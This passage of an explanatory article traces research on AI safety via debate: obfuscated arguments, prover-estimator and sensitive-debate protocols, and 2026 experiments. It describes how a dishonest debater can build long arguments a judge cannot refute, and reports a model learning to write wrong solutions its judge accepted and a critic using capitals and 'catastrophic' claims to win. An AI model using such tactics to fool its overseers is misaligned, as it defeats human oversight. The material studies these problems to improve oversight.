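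In the honest "Switch" tree, the largest disagreement at any leaf was over a step that the honest player was about 100% sure of and the dishonest player about 96% sure of. Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If an argument has sixty steps and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all correct is only about 30%. A dishonest player can therefore reject the conclusion without saying anything unreasonable about any single step.

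To side with the honest player at a leaf, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. For example, if "about 100%" means 99.9%, that prediction earns a better logarithmic score on average than 96% only if the true probability is above 98.9%. A layperson who has spent five minutes on an unfamiliar physics problem will rarely be that sure. In the 1,024-leaf example from logic, even a judge who wrongly rejected only 1% of true claims would reject about ten true leaves for every false one.

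### Could the judge rule such arguments out?

The structure of an obfuscated argument usually bears no relation to how anyone came to believe its conclusion. A judge might therefore detect one by demanding that players give their real reasons, but Barnes and Christiano pointed out that an honest player often can't do this either. An expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut based on intuition. In the debate, they have to justify the intuition or lay out the whole argument without it, and either way the judge sees something unlike the expert's own reasoning.

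Judges could also ban particular styles of argument. On AXRP, Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like, and the debate setup deliberately puts judges in that position.

In the comments on the December report, a reader suggested using the experts' knowledge instead, by letting an honest player who thinks an argument is obfuscated start a debate about whether it is. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the player's reasons to be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels likely to get messy and another feels cleaner. That may be an excellent reason, but the physicist can't break it into steps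 for a layperson to check. So an argument can look suspicious to every expert and still succeed if none of them can explain the suspicion to the judge.

Another reader proposed that both players write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. The honest player could then quote any contradiction or unsupported statement, and the dishonest player would have to produce the sentences that supported it. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she imagined people running debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough for the players to write down. In complexity theory terms, debate then reaches only MA, roughly the problems where someone can write out a proof for the judge to check, and not the much larger class PSPACE, which it could reach according to the 2018 paper.

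It also removes much of the reason for having a debate. Barnes and Christiano noted that if there is enough time and computing power to check that many steps, both players can submit their complete proofs to a model trained to imitate a human checker.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a system that writes software to show how much work it takes to write out a full argument in advance. In an ordinary debate, the system submits a large change to a program, and a second system points to one function that seems to return the wrong value. The two argue until the judge only has to check something like which version of a library the program uses. If the first system must write everything out in advance, it has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

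## What the tests established and how the team judged debate

Barnes and Christiano don't say who answered the August call. They thank four frequent debaters who also helped the team work out what was going wrong (Chris Painter, Mark Xu, Ronny Fernandez and Mihnea Maftei) and four contractors (Adam Scherlis, Kevin Liu, Rohan Kapoor and Kunal Sharda). Some of them may have joined because of the call, but at least Painter had already worked on the 2019 debates.

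Barnes and Christiano don't give win rates either, so readers can't tell how close the final rules came to the target of 90% correct judgements that the team had set in 2019, or whether an outside volunteer ever beat a trained honest debater. Barnes had first run into the problem in 2019 while playing both sides of the water-pipe debate, so the main finding didn't depend on a volunteer. The 2020 work added the recipe, the physics trees and the judgement that the problem was general.

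### How solid the finding was

In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that a dishonest player can build obfuscated arguments. The researchers had written a number of them, "eyeballed" them, and decided that someone could get good at writing them with practice. That persuaded the team to move on to other work, but she thought the case was "really not very solid" and didn't expect it to convince other people.

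One weakness is that Barnes and Christiano both wrote the dishonest trees and judged how hard the flaws were to find. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, Barnes replied, "Not systematically". A physicist who hadn't helped write the iceberg tree might have found its flaw quickly. Judges shown unlabeled honest and dishonest trees might have learned to tell them apart.

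Barnes wanted someone to run such tests, but she doubted that a negative result would settle much. People don't normally think in obfuscated arguments, so they may be bad at inventing them, while a model trained to win debates could become very good at it. The worry is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute with the kind of experiment that produced it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put more weight on the evidence than Barnes did. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in her experiments, and that debaters in some settings are therefore likely to drift towards it. The water-pipe debate supports the first claim, because Barnes wasn't looking for the problem when she found it, but the second claim relies on one team's debates and a few trees.

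### Why the hope for debate shrank

Barnes and Christiano nevertheless gave up much of what they had hoped debate could do. The 2018 paper had shown that a judge with little time could use a perfect debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

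The team believed that cross-examination extended this to NEXP, a class of problems where a written proof of the answer may be exponentially long. Because a saved copy of the debater will answer questions about any step, the debater has in effect committed to the whole proof without writing it down. So if a person could understand each step of an argument for the right answer, debate could reward that answer even if the whole argument was too long for anyone to read.

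Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The team knew that real debaters wouldn't have it, but hoped that a model could use its own concepts to find the parts of a huge argument that mattered and show the judge only those. In an obfuscated argument, the honest player can't find those parts this way.

Barnes told Filan that if the opponent has no idea where the flaw is, choosing a branch at random each time would work just as well. The debate is then a spot check. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, one of them false, it would take about 3,000 random debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf, so checking every leaf would be quicker.

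This is why Barnes and Christiano thought that debaters with limited computing power could reach only MA, where someone has to write out the whole proof for the judge. Barnes wasn't sure the team had the formal details right. The reasoning is fairly simple when every step of an argument must hold, but less so when any one of several alternatives would be enough.

Debate could still help a judge with arguments too large for a person to understand alone, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training, or remained sound despite a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

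An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Barnes later cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without being shown any translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly, but the evidence for its translation lies in patterns across an enormous amount of text.

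In principle, a debater could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that it worked on each half of the training data, then letting the opponent choose which half to challenge. But a model doesn't normally keep a record of how well a rule worked on each example, so neither player would know which half to pick.

This matters for safety because the team wanted supervisors to learn everything a model knows about the plans it recommends. If a model expects a plan to cause harm but knows this only from such patterns, its opponent may be unable to prove the harm to the judge.

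### Amplification and learning the prior

Barnes thought iterated amplification had the same problem. The person using it might split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer reliably. If they split the question about RSA-2048 at X, for example, the model could give a plausible "no" to both halves, and the person would conclude that the number is prime. Barnes wrote that one can't always tell a bad split that gives a wrong answer from a good split that gives a right one without unpacking the whole tree.

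This mattered more to her than what happened to debate itself. She told Filan that she mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They studied it because it was easier than amplification to test with people. Simulating an amplification tree with thirty questions takes thirty people, each without the full context, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. She expected a winning dishonest strategy in debate to correspond to a problem in amplification.

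On this view, the rules were mainly a way to find out which problems changing them could fix. The experiments had achieved much of that purpose, since a rule change could fix the ambiguity about the iceberg but apparently not obfuscated arguments. Barnes said that Irving was more hopeful about using something like debate directly, which would give him more reason to keep repairing it.

The team turned to an idea called learning the prior, or imitative generalization, to handle knowledge that comes from patterns in data. In Barnes's example, people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. The method searches for written instructions that help them label the training photographs correctly and that they find believable. "If there is snow, it's a husky" might work on every training photograph, but people would doubt it as a rule about dogs. They then use the best instructions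 to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels. Debaters could cite such instructions instead of justifying every rule of thumb from scratch. In 2021 Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, partly because it is unclear how to put everything a large model knows into a form that people can understand.

### Giving the opponent an easier job

Irving returned to obfuscated arguments while at the UK AI Security Institute. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has four steps:

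1. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round.

In every round but the last, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit the estimate he gave for the claim they support. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim itself is true. Alice gains points if Bob is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he is wrong in the other direction, and Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

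Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, and the judge rules on it. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false sub-claim and would have failed nine times in ten.

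Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and doesn't need much more computing power than hers. If Alice tells the truth, she can secure a minimum reward whatever strategy Bob uses, as long as she can answer all her sub-claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the conclusion.

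The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find it. The proof builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the truth, which the people running a real debate don't know, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

To see why Alice needs stability, suppose she has a true claim that depends on a hundred steps all being right. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being right, which is only one percentage point too low, yet together his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can gain very little by correcting him. An honest Bob would give the same estimates if one step really were wrong. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so Alice loses in both.

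A conclusion based on many separate pieces of evidence is safer. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority. Bob would therefore have to be off by about 25 percentage points on average for each favourable study, and Alice could earn much more by challenging him.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how the original proof defined stability, and joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 revision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe, and one of its conditions is a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

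### Barnes's reply

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on the day it appeared, 17 June 2025. She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. A judge could always avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how a judge could do that and still accept long honest arguments. She didn't think the new protocol solved their original examples.

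Jacob Pfau disagreed, writing that the work should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Barnes is right about the problem as she and Christiano posed it, since an honest Alice whose argument has a hundred necessary steps still loses. But the new protocol changes which mistake a judge makes. In the human experiments, an obfuscated argument could win because nobody could refute it. The new rules would instead deny a system credit for some true answers, which is a much safer mistake.

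In the same comment, Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics. Relying more on independent lines of evidence could perhaps have made their arguments more stable. Suppose a judge is right about any one point 90% of the time. If an argument depends on three points, the judge gets all three right only 73% of the time. If the honest debater instead offers three independent arguments and the judge goes with the majority, the judge is right 97% of the time. The honest physics trees were mostly long chains in which a judge often had to be 99% sure of a single step, so better tactics might have changed the result.

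Barnes also thought it plausible that her general recipe wouldn't work for every claim, given some fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She could easily think of things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them, such as what a sentence in another language means. But she said these cases might be relatively rare.

Irving agreed with her comment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted to test whether better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer "with very high reliability". An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The 90% target came from this reasoning, and Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau.

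Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments are available. Debaters would see a textbook's proof, which the judge couldn't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof. The honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural, which is a matter of taste and hard to break into steps. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

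### A limit on better rules

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers replace Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

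Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and she says 66 do. If most do not, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If she says only 50 do, a single false answer may be enough to change the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in fifty. Bob can reject the second argument because it is too sensitive to a single false answer.

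If a debate has three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie in any one debate. About 300 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every leaf would take 99^3 judgements, or about 970,000.

This protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average. Bob can also calculate what to do without knowing Alice's strategy. Honesty is the best strategy for each player, whatever the other does.

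Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer human answers than theirs if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. When an argument is a chain of necessary steps, the number of checks required grows with the length of the chain. This strongly supports the view that changing the rules won't solve the problem of long, fragile arguments, at least when the opponent's own knowledge doesn't help.

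Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters understood an argument well enough to find a flaw in it. They could do this for the proof of a primality test, but not for the argument about the factors of RSA-2048. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### The experiments of 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only wrote solutions, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the model also learned to criticise its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed fairly steady. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about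 45% of the gap.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even the shorter critiques used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. A limit of up to 150 words kept training stable but left less room for detailed objections.

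The main comparison didn't test for obfuscated arguments. The critic wrote one critique of each solution, and the players didn't pursue a disputed step through further rounds. The results can't show how often the judge accepted a wrong solution because the critic knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people across five experiments judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from groups whose members voted, with some votes counting more than others.

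These results show that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but they are far below the 90% that the OpenAI team had wanted. They also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The researchers assigned each debater a side and gave it three turns of at most 100 words, so neither had room to build a large argument tree. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments only when describing the theory of prover-estimator debate, and none of the experiments they list tests for such arguments.
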